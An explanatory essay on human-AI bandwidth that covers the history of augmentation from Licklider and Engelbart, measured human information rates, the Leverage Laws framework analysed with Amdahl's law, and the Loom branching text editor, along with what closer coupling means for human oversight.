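# Human-AI Bandwidth: Tools That Connect People More Closely to AI Models, and Their Safety Implications

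## What does it mean to connect a person more closely to an AI model?

Human-AI bandwidth is the rate at which useful information can pass between a person and an AI model. The rate differs by direction because most people type more slowly than they read. A model can also produce text faster than anyone can read it. Researchers and tool builders have tried to increase bandwidth with text editors that display many continuations at once, such as Loom, with models that listen and talk in real time, and with brain-computer interfaces, which pick up signals from the nervous system. The aim is to make a person and an existing model work as a single system. People disagree about whether that would be good for safety, partly because they mean different things by it.

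Suppose a researcher wants to write an argument about what generative AI has done to the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses roughly this request as its running example. In a chat window, she types a question, waits a few seconds, reads a page-long answer, and replies that the second point is wrong. She could instead steer the model sentence by sentence. It offers several versions of the next sentence, and she keeps one, cuts it in half, writes the following sentence herself, and asks for more. Or she could hand the whole job to an agent, leave, and read the finished report when she gets back.

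Latency is the delay between one side's action and the other side's response. It may be under a second when she steers the model sentence by sentence, and an hour or more when she hands the job to the agent. Coupling is how often, how quickly and how richly a person and a model affect each other's work while it is going on. Steering by the sentence couples them tightly, while handing over the job hardly couples them because ideas she has after that can't reach the draft. Tighter coupling doesn't necessarily raise throughput, which is the amount of finished, usable work the pair produce in a given time. Using the agent may well give higher throughput if its report holds up, but spending the afternoon chasing references that don't exist would reduce it.

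Augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can think or do while the person keeps directing the work. An agent, by contrast, is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. Technically, a system is an agent because it runs in a loop. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the model plans and reasons, and software called the harness turns the model's output into actions, such as a web search, and feeds the results back as new input. Writing with a model one sentence at a time also involves a loop, but the person is part of it and must read and act on each sentence before the draft continues.

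"Human in the loop" is a looser term for any system in which a person must take part or give approval. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses a four-level scale that ranges from software that cannot take a further step without the user's confirmation to "human-out-of-the-loop". An agent that works alone for an hour and then asks permission to send an email has a human in the loop, but the two are barely coupled.

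### How a language model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A thousand-word essay takes more than a thousand runs. This process makes it possible to steer by the sentence, because a person can stop it between any two tokens, edit the text and let it continue, and the model will treat the edit as part of the text it has to continue. She can also run the same opening ten times and get ten different continuations.

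How the model continues an opening text depends on its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed a network enormous amounts of data over weeks or months to produce a base model. In post-training, they refine it, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. A base model for text has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper, since both are plausible continuations.

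To get a conversation out of a base model, someone has to write the start of one. Linus Lee reproduces an example in *Thoughts at the boundary between machine and mind* (2022), an opening of about 800 tokens for Google's Gopher model. It introduces, in ordinary prose, a conversation between a user and Gopher, a knowledgeable and polite assistant that always tells the truth. Post-training builds that role into a chat assistant, so the user can just make a request. This is much more convenient, but it gives the user less control over what kind of document they and the model are writing.

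### Where the idea came from

The idea is much older than the machines that could support it. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, called for "very close coupling" between people and computers when users still submitted a job and came back later for the printout. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other.

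Licklider argued for faster interaction with computers by imagining a commander who uses one to direct a battle. The commander formulates a problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, then prints twenty feet of numbers that only suggest another tactic to simulate. The delay is about a week, and the computer is running for less than six minutes of it. A faster processor would barely shorten the delay, because nearly all of it is spent getting the problem in and the answer out.

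In 1957 Licklider tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as looking things up, plotting and calculating. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on the intelligibility of speech into comparable form, and then a few seconds seeing what they showed. The percentage is unreliable because he studied only himself, and he admitted that the sampling was inadequate. The exercise led him to a division of labour in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines do the routine work in between.

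Licklider described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices", and he thought that language might be the most serious obstacle to their partnership with computers. People give each other goals, whereas the computers of 1960 needed every step spelled out. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, which makes the partnership practical. They have also made agents practical, because a machine that accepts a goal can pursue it alone.

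This would not have surprised Licklider, who conceded the distant future to machines alone and treated symbiosis as an interim that might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. He also distinguished symbiosis from automation that had fallen short of its goal, where the people who remain are there "more to help than to be helped". Feng and colleagues' agent puts its user close to that role when it asks for help because it lacks a password.

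*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, gave the word "augmentation" its present sense of raising a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart's example is an architect working at a three-foot-wide screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect marks two points on a hillside and sees the distance between them. He enters walls and a floor, and the building appears. When he checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The computer needs little intelligence for these tasks, and the architect benefits because he gets each answer while he still has the question in mind.

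Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system, a trained person together with tools, language and methods. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" on the understanding that the system becomes more intelligent while the person's native intelligence stays the same. To show how much depends on the channel, he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing with it was slower and less precise, and had to be larger when the writer hurried. He asked what commerce or government would look like if nobody had ever had a handier tool.

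The brick shows that a worse tool slows the user down. It doesn't show that a better tool would speed her up by as much, because at some point her hand is no longer what limits her speed. Engelbart would reply that a better tool changes how people work, and that a writer whose machine copies old passages at a sweep of a stylus can build drafts from rearranged pieces and so keep track of more complicated trains of thought. That is plausible, and anyone who has used a word processor will recognise it, but he did not measure it. He wrote that no existing theory could evaluate such a system and that the work would need experiments.

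Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, applied the idea to machine learning. They distinguish two views of what computers are for. In cognitive outsourcing, a person gives the machine a problem and gets back an answer. In cognitive transformation, the machine gives the person new operations and representations to think with, as Descartes did when he showed how to express geometry in algebra. They write that AI research has mostly pursued outsourcing and has often competed with augmentation research for funding and talent.

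Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A letter of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts could produce one from just 40. The control for boldness uses the difference, *b*, between the average of those 40 numbers over a handful of bold fonts and their average over some fonts that are not bold. If *z* is the 40 numbers for the designer's own font, then *z* + *ab* gives a bolder version, and the designer picks *a*. When the network makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the crossbar, as professional designers do. This keeps open the hole in the letter, which would soon fill if the strokes were only thickened. Someone who works with such a control for long enough may begin to think in its terms, which is the transformation Carter and Nielsen have in mind.

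Text prompts give far less control than this. Lee calls them a coarse interface because they take time to write, hold limited information, and do not vary smoothly. A user cannot, for example, make a paragraph exactly 10% more specific. But controls like Carter and Nielsen's also reproduce correlations the model learned from its training data. In some face models, adding a smile makes the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures. Carter and Nielsen offer only demonstrations as evidence, and they concede that their standard of success, whether a tool helps people think in new ways, is subjective and hard to measure. Cyborgism, a later proposal in which a person and a model work as one system steered only by the person's preferences, has the same ambition.

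### Width, speed and control

A closer connection can mean that more information passes between the person and the model, that responses come faster, or that the person keeps a larger share of the decisions. Engelbart's architect has all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but real tools often improve one by weakening another.

Feng and colleagues hold the model, its tools and the computer fixed and change only the user's role. As an operator, the user plans the work and opens the search engine herself, and the agent suggests queries or summarises a report when she presses a key. As a collaborator, she edits a plan that the agent has drafted, assigns it the reading, and keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. Communication between user and agent is richest and most frequent in this second role. But the agent may be busy with a long task when she wants it, which can slow its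 response, and it makes some decisions that she would have made herself as an operator.

The user's role keeps shrinking after that. A consultant can comment, ask for changes and pause the agent, but may have no way to take over its work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an approver as having to step in only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve. An observer's agent makes every decision itself. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design choice and does not simply rise with capability, since a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

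Faster tools can also leave fewer decisions to the user. Carter and Nielsen describe a drawing tool by Zhu and colleagues, built on a model trained on 50,000 pictures of shoes. When the user roughs in a sole, the tool makes the whole shoe narrower and sleeker and adds black piping that she never drew. One stroke changes much of the shoe, but she has chosen few of those changes. This hardly matters for a shoe, but a tool that helped with a research argument in the same way might add a premise the user never chose.

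An agent that must ask before every step has the opposite problem. The person formally makes the decisions, but she sends back only a yes or a no, and the work stops until she replies.

The first safety question is whether closer coupling changes what people can do. The usual method is an uplift study, which Bengio and colleagues define as a comparison between people who have access to a model and a baseline such as internet access without AI. This measures the value of having the model at all. To measure the value of closer coupling, researchers need to compare two ways of using the same model, and good uplift results are no substitute for that comparison.

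Coupling may also change oversight, which is a person's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. Someone who approves every sentence of a report has seen more than someone who reads only the finished report, but she may also have got used to saying yes. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk at Level 1 of an autonomy scale, before the AI becomes a "consultant" at Level 2.

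Closer coupling might also make people more capable of misuse, because a wider or faster channel works as well for someone planning an attack as for someone writing about the economy.

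## How fast can useful information pass between a person and a model?

Licklider wrote in 1960 that people are narrow-band devices. Researchers have since measured human information rates of about 5 to 50 bits a second, depending on the activity and on how they count. By comparison, people expect at least 100 million bits a second from a home internet connection.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) introduces the idea with the game of Twenty Questions. The answers to twenty well-chosen questions single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have picked from about a million things in the few seconds allowed. That is about 20 bits in a few seconds, or 10 bits a second or less.

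Converting text to bits requires an estimate of how predictable the text is. If the 26 letters and a space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.8 bits. English carries less because it is much easier to guess. After "the United Stat", for example, the next letter is almost certain. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had people guess texts one letter at a time, and later researchers usually take a figure of about one bit per character from his 1951 paper. At that rate, with five characters to a word, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second.

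Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded about 169,000 volunteers copying sentences in an online test. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies of silent reading and 77 of reading aloud. For listening, he cites a 1969 review by Foulke and Sticht, who concluded that as speech gets faster, comprehension falls slowly up to about 275 words a minute and quickly beyond that. A model's speed depends on the model and the hardware, so the last row of the table uses an illustrative 100 tokens a second. It assumes five characters per token, roughly the value in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026).

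| Channel | Direction | Words a minute | Bits a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, average volunteer | person to model | 52 | 4 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Typing, expert | person to model | 120 | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Speaking, audiobook pace | person to model | 140–180 | 12–15 | Brysbaert |
| Speaking, reading aloud | person to model | 183 | 15 | Brysbaert |
| Listening, before comprehension drops steeply | model to person | up to 275 | up to 23 | Brysbaert |
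| Silent reading, non-fiction | model to person | 238 | 20 | Brysbaert |
| Model output at 100 tokens a second | before anyone reads it | 6,000 | 500 | illustration |

A model at that speed writes a 3,000-word report in half a minute, and the average adult needs nearly 13 minutes to read it. Even at a tenth of that speed, the model would write faster than the person could read. Making the model faster therefore does little to help her take in information more quickly, although it shortens the wait before she can start reading.

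In the other direction, the average volunteer in Dhakal and colleagues' study types at less than a quarter of average reading speed, and talking is roughly three times as fast as typing. These figures overstate how fast people can give a model instructions, because the volunteers copied sentences they had just read, and Brysbaert's 183 words per minute comes from people reading aloud from a page. A user instructing a model has to work out what to say as she goes. The typists were also mostly young people who had come to a website to test their typing, and 72% had taken a typing course.

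*A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's silent reading rate is highly similar to their most efficient listening rate. Ordinary speech is slower than either, so a voice model that talks at a narrator's pace delivers fewer words per minute than a person could read on a screen.

### Why the published figures differ

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour in general conveys about 10 bits of information a second. They measure how much a person's choices narrow down what happens next, counting only the choices that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) calls this quantity "task-relevant information flow". For example, a typist who strikes a key in 91 milliseconds instead of 92 produces the same page, so the difference in timing isn't counted.

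Formally, let *A* be the set of actions a person might take in the next second, each with probability *p*. The uncertainty about which one she will take is the entropy:

*H*(*A*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Zheng and Meister subtract *H*(*A*|*C*) from *H*(*A*). *H*(*A*|*C*) is the uncertainty about the actions *A* that remains for an observer who knows the whole context *C*, including the task, and it is treated as noise. For a typist who makes no mistakes, it is zero because the manuscript determines every keystroke, so all of *H*(*A*) counts as information. An expert typing 120 words a minute makes ten keystrokes a second, each carrying about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

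Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers don't explain people's low information rates, citing competitors who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of some 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 11.8 bits a second, with very little movement. Competitors also tend to split their time evenly between looking and turning, which would be odd if their hands were much slower than their perception.

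The estimates in Zheng and Meister's table vary more than their headline figure suggests: about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, and 30 to 50 for recognising objects in a half-second glimpse. The reading estimate looks high. Zheng and Meister derive it from eye movements, assuming that the eye takes in seven to nine letters at each pause. Brysbaert finds that most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute, which is about 18 to 30 characters a second if a word and its space take six. Zheng and Meister say that many of their numbers are accurate only to within a factor of two. That hardly matters for their question of why the senses take in about a hundred million times more information than behaviour uses, but it matters a lot for designing an editor.

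The best-known figure for speech is much higher, at about 39 bits a second. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) recorded 170 people reading short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied the number of syllables spoken per second by the average information in a syllable, estimated from large collections of written text. A Basque syllable carries 4.8 bits and a Vietnamese one 8.0, but people speak more slowly in languages with more information per syllable. The resulting rates cluster around 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of about 5.

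Most of the gap between 39 and 10 bits a second comes from how much context the person guessing is assumed to have. Coupé and colleagues let the guesser know only the previous syllable, and only if it belongs to the same word, so the guesser starts each new word with no context. Shannon's estimate of one bit per character assumes the reader knows all the preceding text. By that measure, English at 160 words a minute carries 13 bits a second, a third of Coupé and colleagues' figure. Zheng and Meister write that the methods section of the speech paper acknowledges that the true rate is lower. The section states only that a wider context would refine the estimate, but they are right that the rate would be lower, because extra context cannot on average make the next syllable harder to guess. Coupé and colleagues also cut out every pause longer than 150 milliseconds. That is sensible for comparing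 languages, but it raises the rate above what a person would reach when dictating to a model, because people pause to think.

Even the figure of one bit per character is a convention. *The transmission sense of information* (2008) repeats the calculation for the same typist with Shannon's upper estimate of 1.3 bits per character and 4.5 letters per word, and gets 11.7 bits a second. Shannon thought that uncertainty about the next character levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses language models to repeat his guessing game at scale and finds structure in English over much longer distances. A reader who remembers more of the text therefore predicts each new character better than Shannon's volunteers did, and gets less information from it.

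*Leverage Laws* (Loosmore, 2026) gives another figure for speech, a ceiling "near 20 bits/sec", without a citation or calculation. At one bit per character, that is 240 words a minute. People can talk that fast. Brysbaert describes a 1901 experiment in which Huey asked twenty students to read aloud as fast as they could, and they reached 275 words a minute. So 20 bits per second is a reasonable ceiling for a person in a hurry, about 50% more than a narrator's 13.

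### From rates to hours saved

Loosmore's proposal, published in April 2026, turns these rates into a measure of how much work a person gets out of an agent. Its central quantity is leverage, the hours of human work that the agent replaces divided by the human hours spent on it:

leverage = hours displaced / (planning + interruptions + review)

For the researcher who wants an argument about AI and the American economy, planning time is the time she spends writing the brief. Interruption time is the time she spends on the agent's question about whether she means wages or output. Review time is the time she spends reading and checking the report. The agent's running time is not counted, because she can do something else while it works.

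Loosmore then asks how long each exchange takes. Let ρᵢₙ be the rate at which information passes into the agent from the person, and ρₒᵤₜ the rate at which it passes out of the agent to the person. If an exchange moves *I* bits in total and a share α of them goes from the person to the agent, the time it takes is:

*t* = α*I*/ρᵢₙ + (1 − α)*I*/ρₒᵤₜ

Dividing *I* by *t* gives the effective rate of the exchange:

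ρ = 1 / (α/ρᵢₙ + (1 − α)/ρₒᵤₜ)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, which is closer to the slower rate than an ordinary average is. A driver who covers half the distance at 20 miles an hour and the other half at 60 averages 30, because she spends most of her time at the slower speed.

Suppose the researcher types at 4 bits a second and reads at 20, and that 80% of the information in planning goes from her to the agent. The effective rate is 4.8 bits a second. Doubling her reading speed raises it to 4.9, and doubling her typing speed raises it to 9.1. If only 10% of the information in review comes from her, the effective rate is 14 bits a second. Doubling her typing speed raises that to 17, and doubling her reading speed raises it to 21. Loosmore concludes that voice input mainly helps with planning and that better displays mainly help with review.

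The formula adds the times for the two directions, so it assumes that information flows only one way at a time. Someone who listens while typing could in principle exchange information faster than the formula predicts. Zheng and Meister's survey suggests that the gain would be small, because people faced with two competing tasks reliably delay the second, and can follow only one conversation at a party.

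Loosmore expects most of the future gains to come from the agent's side, and writes that a well-designed dashboard or diagram conveys "orders of magnitude more bits per second" than prose. That is hard to reconcile with Zheng and Meister's estimates that the light-sensitive cones of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but people act on only about ten. A chart of wages by age group does work better than three pages describing it, but probably because the few bits a reader needs are easier to find, not because the chart conveys more of them. If so, better displays help by leaving things out, and the gain depends on how well the agent chooses what to omit.

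The next step is the claim that Loosmore calls a conservation law. Every task needs a certain amount of information from the person if the agent is to succeed, and whatever she leaves out of the instructions she must supply later:

*I*(task) ≤ *I*(planning) + *I*(interruptions) + *I*(review)

The right-hand side can be larger because people repeat themselves or specify more than the task requires. Each of the three also has a multiplier, *c*, for overheads such as switching attention back to a half-forgotten job, so each takes time *cI*/ρ. If the researcher forgets to mention that she cares only about wages, either the agent asks, or she notices the omission when she reads four pages on productivity.

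This is a familiar description of delegation, but as a law it is nearly true by definition, since Loosmore defines the required information as whatever the agent must receive in order to succeed. It also has exceptions. The agent may guess correctly, or find the answer in the researcher's earlier drafts, which Loosmore handles by letting accumulated memory reduce what she has to say. She may not know that she cares about wages until she sees the draft, so she could not have told the agent beforehand. She may also accept a report that is slightly off, in which case nobody supplies the missing information and the task has in effect changed. Loosmore describes the later phases as more expensive, but states in the paper's list of open problems that the framework does not assert how the multipliers compare.

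The last step is a ceiling. Loosmore supposes that the agent becomes ever more capable and that its shared memory with the person grows without limit. Interruptions then disappear because the agent has nothing left to ask, and review disappears because machines do the checking. Planning remains, because each task contains something new that no memory could supply. Writing *I*(novel) for that new information gives:

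maximum leverage = hours displaced × ρᵢₙ / *I*(novel)

### A worked example

Suppose a task would take a person 8 hours and needs 10,000 bits of new instruction. At 10 bits a second, giving the instructions takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the agent asks no questions and the person spends 2 hours reviewing the result, her total is about 2 hours 17 minutes, and the leverage is 8 divided by 2.28, or about 3.5.

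| Change | Her time | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 h 17 min | 3.5 |
| Instructions twice as fast | 2 h 8 min | 3.7 |
| Instructions instantaneous | 2 h | 4.0 |
| Review takes half as long | 1 h 17 min | 6.3 |
| No review | 17 min | 29 |

Halving the review time raises leverage far more than any improvement to the input channel, even a perfect one. An average typist, at 4.3 bits a second, would need 39 minutes to type the instructions and would still have a leverage of 3.0. No one who checks the work can reach the ceiling of 29, and under this formula skipping the check raises leverage whether or not the work is right.

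The example underestimates how long it takes to write the instructions. At one bit per character, 10,000 bits is a brief of about 2,000 words, which an expert typist can copy out in 17 minutes. Few people could compose it that quickly, because deciding what they want slows them down, and a faster keyboard would not help much with that.

The review is also slow for reasons that have little to do with bandwidth. If the result is a 3,000-word report, reading it takes 13 of the 120 minutes. She spends the rest looking up references, redoing a calculation, or thinking about whether the conclusion follows. Loosmore's formula would need a review multiplier of more than 9 to account for this, so most of the review time would come from a number that nobody has measured. Loosmore says the multipliers cover switching attention, rework, and getting one's bearings again, but does not mention checking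 whether something is true.

### When the person is the slow step

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the general argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. Suppose that a fraction *p* of a job can run *s* times faster and that the rest cannot speed up at all. The whole job then runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If a tenth of the job cannot speed up, the whole job can never run more than ten times as fast, however many processors work on the rest.

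Amdahl's law applies to Loosmore's worked example, though Loosmore does not mention it. Instructions take up 17 of the person's 137 minutes, so *p* is about 0.12. Doubling the input rate makes her part of the job 1.07 times faster, and an infinite input rate would make it only 1.14 times faster. A faster processor would have helped Licklider's commander just as little.

The law also applies to the time until the task is finished. The task takes 8 hours by hand and 3 hours 17 minutes with an agent that runs for one hour, which is 2.4 times faster. An agent that finishes instantly would cut the time to 2 hours 17 minutes, so the most that agent speed alone can achieve is a 3.5-fold speedup. As agents get faster, the person accounts for more of the elapsed time, which makes it more tempting to take her out of the process. Her share is 28% if the agent needs six hours and 96% if it needs six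 minutes.

The person is not always the slow step, though. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives timings for CowPilot, a system that lets people step in while an agent carries out web tasks. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9. The tasks would have gone about 1.26 times faster if people had responded instantly, and about 1.66 times faster if the agent had been twice as fast. Participants gave a neutral rating when asked whether they had finished sooner than they would have alone.

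The leverage ratio also leaves out the time a person spends watching. CowPilot's users had to keep watching the agent to know when to step in, but the 23.9 seconds don't include that time, and Loosmore's denominator has no term for it. A user who watches throughout spends the whole 117 seconds on the task, so her leverage may well be below one. This matters most for tightly coupled tools, where the person stays at the screen the whole time.

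Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, so one way around its limit is to do more jobs. Running several agents at once does not help in the worked example, because each task still takes 2 hours 17 minutes of the person's time, which limits them to three and a half tasks in an 8-hour day. Repeating the same task helps a little. Loosmore points out that a task scheduled to run many times needs its instructions only once, and therefore measures leverage over a period of time as well as per task. If the agent writes the same kind of report every week for 50 weeks, the 17 minutes of instruction average about 20 seconds a week. But if the person still spends 2 hours checking each report, leverage rises only from 3.5 to 4. The large gains that Loosmore expects from repetition depend on eliminating review too.

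### How far the framework can be trusted

*Leverage Laws* is a single-author proposal with no measurements. Its arithmetic is sound where it only adds up a person's time, and that is enough to show, without an experiment, that a faster channel helps little when the person spends most of their time on something else. The ceiling depends on more doubtful steps.

Loosmore expects review to disappear as shared memory grows because automated checks and other agents will take over the verifying. But shared memory does not produce a reliable checker, and an agent that knows everything about the researcher's preferences can still get a wage figure wrong. The framework also assumes that the task succeeds, which Loosmore lists as an open problem. If the agent fails 30% of the time, and the researcher catches every failure and has to start again from the beginning, her expected time rises by a factor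 of 1/0.7 and the leverage in the example falls from 3.5 to about 2.5. If she misses a failure, the agent has replaced none of her useful work, although it will appear to have saved her hours.

The input share α causes a smaller problem. Loosmore does not commit to a value for any phase, and says that exploratory planning, where the person is still working out what she wants, runs more evenly in both directions. Yet the argument for the ceiling uses an α of about 0.8 for planning, and its conclusion is that only a faster input rate can raise the ceiling. That is not quite right even at 0.8. With 10 bits a second in and 20 out, the effective rate is 11.1, and an unlimited output rate would raise it to 12.5. If α is 0.5, doubling the output rate to 40 raises the effective rate by a fifth. So for someone who thinks by looking at drafts, what the model shows her also affects the ceiling.

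The hardest problem is defining a useful bit. Loosmore adds the word "useful" to Shannon's unit but lists its formal treatment as an open problem. The closest proposal there is to measure a task's novelty by how unpredictable its description is, given what the agent already knows. Researchers could approximate this today by running a language model over the instructions and adding up the surprisal of each token. But a spelling mistake often has higher surprisal than the word "not", even though only "not" changes what the user wants. Zheng and Meister avoid the difficulty by choosing tasks with a correct answer, such as copying a manuscript, where signal is easy to tell from noise. An essay on the economy has no correct answer, and a one-word reply that rejects its main premise may carry only one bit yet save the researcher an afternoon.

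Loosmore proposes an experiment that could refute part of the framework. Researchers would first establish that planning has a higher input share than review. The same people would then do matched tasks with the same agent under two conditions. One would give them a faster way to instruct the agent, such as dictation, and the other would replace prose summaries of the agent's work with a denser display. The researchers would time planning, interruptions and review separately. Loosmore predicts that dictation will save proportionally more time in planning and the display more in review. Loosmore accepts that roughly equal savings across all phases would refute the split into two directions.

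The prediction could fail if, for instance, people who dictate ramble and the agent misunderstands them. A successful prediction would prove less than a failed one, since few would expect dictation to speed up reading, and it would leave both the conservation claim and the ceiling untested. A separate proposed test is to build up the agent's memory in one field and see whether communication gets faster there but stays the same in an unrelated field. Nobody seems to have published either test in the six months since.

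## How do current tools tighten the connection?

A person who types at 4 bits a second can still direct a long text by choosing between passages that a model writes, as in the text editor Loom. Other tools suggest words while the person types, or listen and talk at the same time. These tools speed up different parts of the exchange and leave different decisions to the model.

### Writing by choosing

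Loom's builder, the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes its origin in an appendix to *Cyborgism*, the essay that proposed the idea. In the summer of 2020, janus could use GPT-3, then OpenAI's new language model, only through a text-adventure game called AI Dungeon. The first continuation was typically far worse than the best of several, but each retry took 15 seconds, so a dozen took three minutes. Often more than one was worth pursuing, but the game could keep only one. So janus wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game in parallel and showed up to a dozen continuations at once. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom.

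Loom organizes a text as a tree. Each node holds a passage, and the path from the root to any node is one version of the text. The person writes an opening and asks for, say, eight continuations. She picks the one she likes and asks for eight more from there. If she doesn't like where a branch is going, she deletes it, goes back to an earlier node and tries another.

Suppose the researcher writing about AI and the American economy opens with "The clearest effect so far has been on". Some branches continue with productivity, some with the hiring of young graduates, and one with electricity prices. She picks a branch about hiring, cuts its second sentence, types "but only in", and asks for eight more. janus works much like this, occasionally adding a word or half a sentence but mostly steering just by choosing among branches. *Cyborgism* bases its case for safety on this arrangement, because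 the person supplies the direction that a base model lacks.

The public code repository for socketteer's *loom* lists commands for splitting a node in two, merging it with its parent, moving it elsewhere in the tree, and saving an edited passage beside the original. Users can change the hidden notes that the software sends to the model at each node. They can also select a token, step through alternatives the model might have produced, and swap one in.

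Loom can also colour each token by its logit, the score the model gave it before the scores were converted into probabilities. This heat map shows where the text could easily have gone another way. If the model gave "hiring" a low score, another run would probably have produced a different topic, so that is a good place to ask for more branches. A chat window normally shows only the finished words, so a nearly certain sentence looks the same as one that came up by luck.

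*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes an early editor of this kind and a way for it to choose where to branch. Branching at fixed intervals often works badly, because the model may give a single next token more than 99% probability, and a second branch there would be incoherent. The paper's adaptive method draws different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then starts a branch from each. With a threshold of 90%, a token with 99% probability will nearly always be the only one drawn. If the candidates instead have probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 10, 8 and 7%, the software draws at least five.

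Trees grow quickly. The largest that janus made has about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch has about 300, so about 97% of the tree lies outside that branch. Reynolds and McDonell therefore added search, chapters and bookmarks. They also gave users two views, one that draws the tree and one that shows a single branch as ordinary text.

Reynolds and McDonell mainly warn about passive use. GPT-3 wrote well enough that people could get a coherent story just by picking branches, and an interface that made generating easy and editing hard encouraged them to do so. They found that a badly designed interface could also damage users' sense that the work was theirs. They responded by making editing easier and adding notes that sit outside the tree. Their evidence is limited, though. Three of their five test users reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before, but the study did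 not compare this with the same people's experience of an ordinary editor.

### How much does a choice convey?

Picking one of *N* branches conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, so one choice among eight conveys at most 3. If a text is *T* tokens long and the person chooses every *L* tokens, the most she can convey by choosing is:

maximum bits = (*T*/*L*) × log₂ *N*

A user who chooses among eight branches every 50 tokens makes 40 choices in a 2,000-token text. Each choice supplies at most 3 bits, for a total of at most 120. Typing the same text would supply about 10,000 bits, assuming five characters per token and one bit per character, so the user steers the whole text with roughly 1% of the information in it.

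Those 120 bits let her reach texts that the model would practically never have written unprompted. Choosing one passage out of eight can make a particular continuation at most eight times as likely, so 40 choices can make a text up to 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶, times as likely. This fits what janus noticed when using GPT-3 heavily, which was that choosing could take the text almost anywhere but could constrain only a limited amount of it at once.

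The other 99% came from the model. The researcher chose hiring over productivity, but the branch she picked may also have contained a claim about wages that she barely noticed. If all eight branches assume that AI caused the fall in graduate hiring, she can remove that assumption only by noticing it and editing the text. A few typed words can then matter more than her next ten choices.

Reading the options before choosing also takes time. The table's figures are calculated assuming that she reads every branch in full at Brysbaert's 238 words a minute and that each token is one five-character word.

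| Branches | Tokens between choices | Maximum bits | Words to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 4,000 | 17 min |
| 8 | 50 | 120 | 16,000 | 67 min |
| 16 | 50 | 160 | 32,000 | 134 min |
| 8 | 25 | 240 | 16,000 | 67 min |

The average volunteer in Dhakal and colleagues' study could copy out 2,000 words in 39 minutes. Producing that much text in Loom takes longer if the user reads all eight branches in full at every step, and she conveys about 0.03 bits a second, compared with the typist's 4. Loom therefore doesn't give her a faster channel to the model, but it saves her from composing the text. It also widens the channel from the model to her by showing her eight possible continuations instead of one.

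In practice she would skim. If she reads the first ten words of each branch and then finishes only the best one, she reads 120 words per choice and needs about 20 minutes for the whole text. But she then judges seven of every eight branches by their first ten words alone.

The table also suggests that such a tool should offer choices more often rather than offer more branches at each choice. Doubling the number of branches adds one bit per choice and doubles the reading, whereas choosing twice as often doubles the bits and adds no reading. However, 25 tokens may be too few to show where a branch is heading. janus usually branches again within a paragraph, and generates continuations until one is good enough, which can take fewer than 5 or more than 100. A choice among 100 passages of 50 tokens conveys at most 6.6 bits, and reading them all would take 21 minutes.

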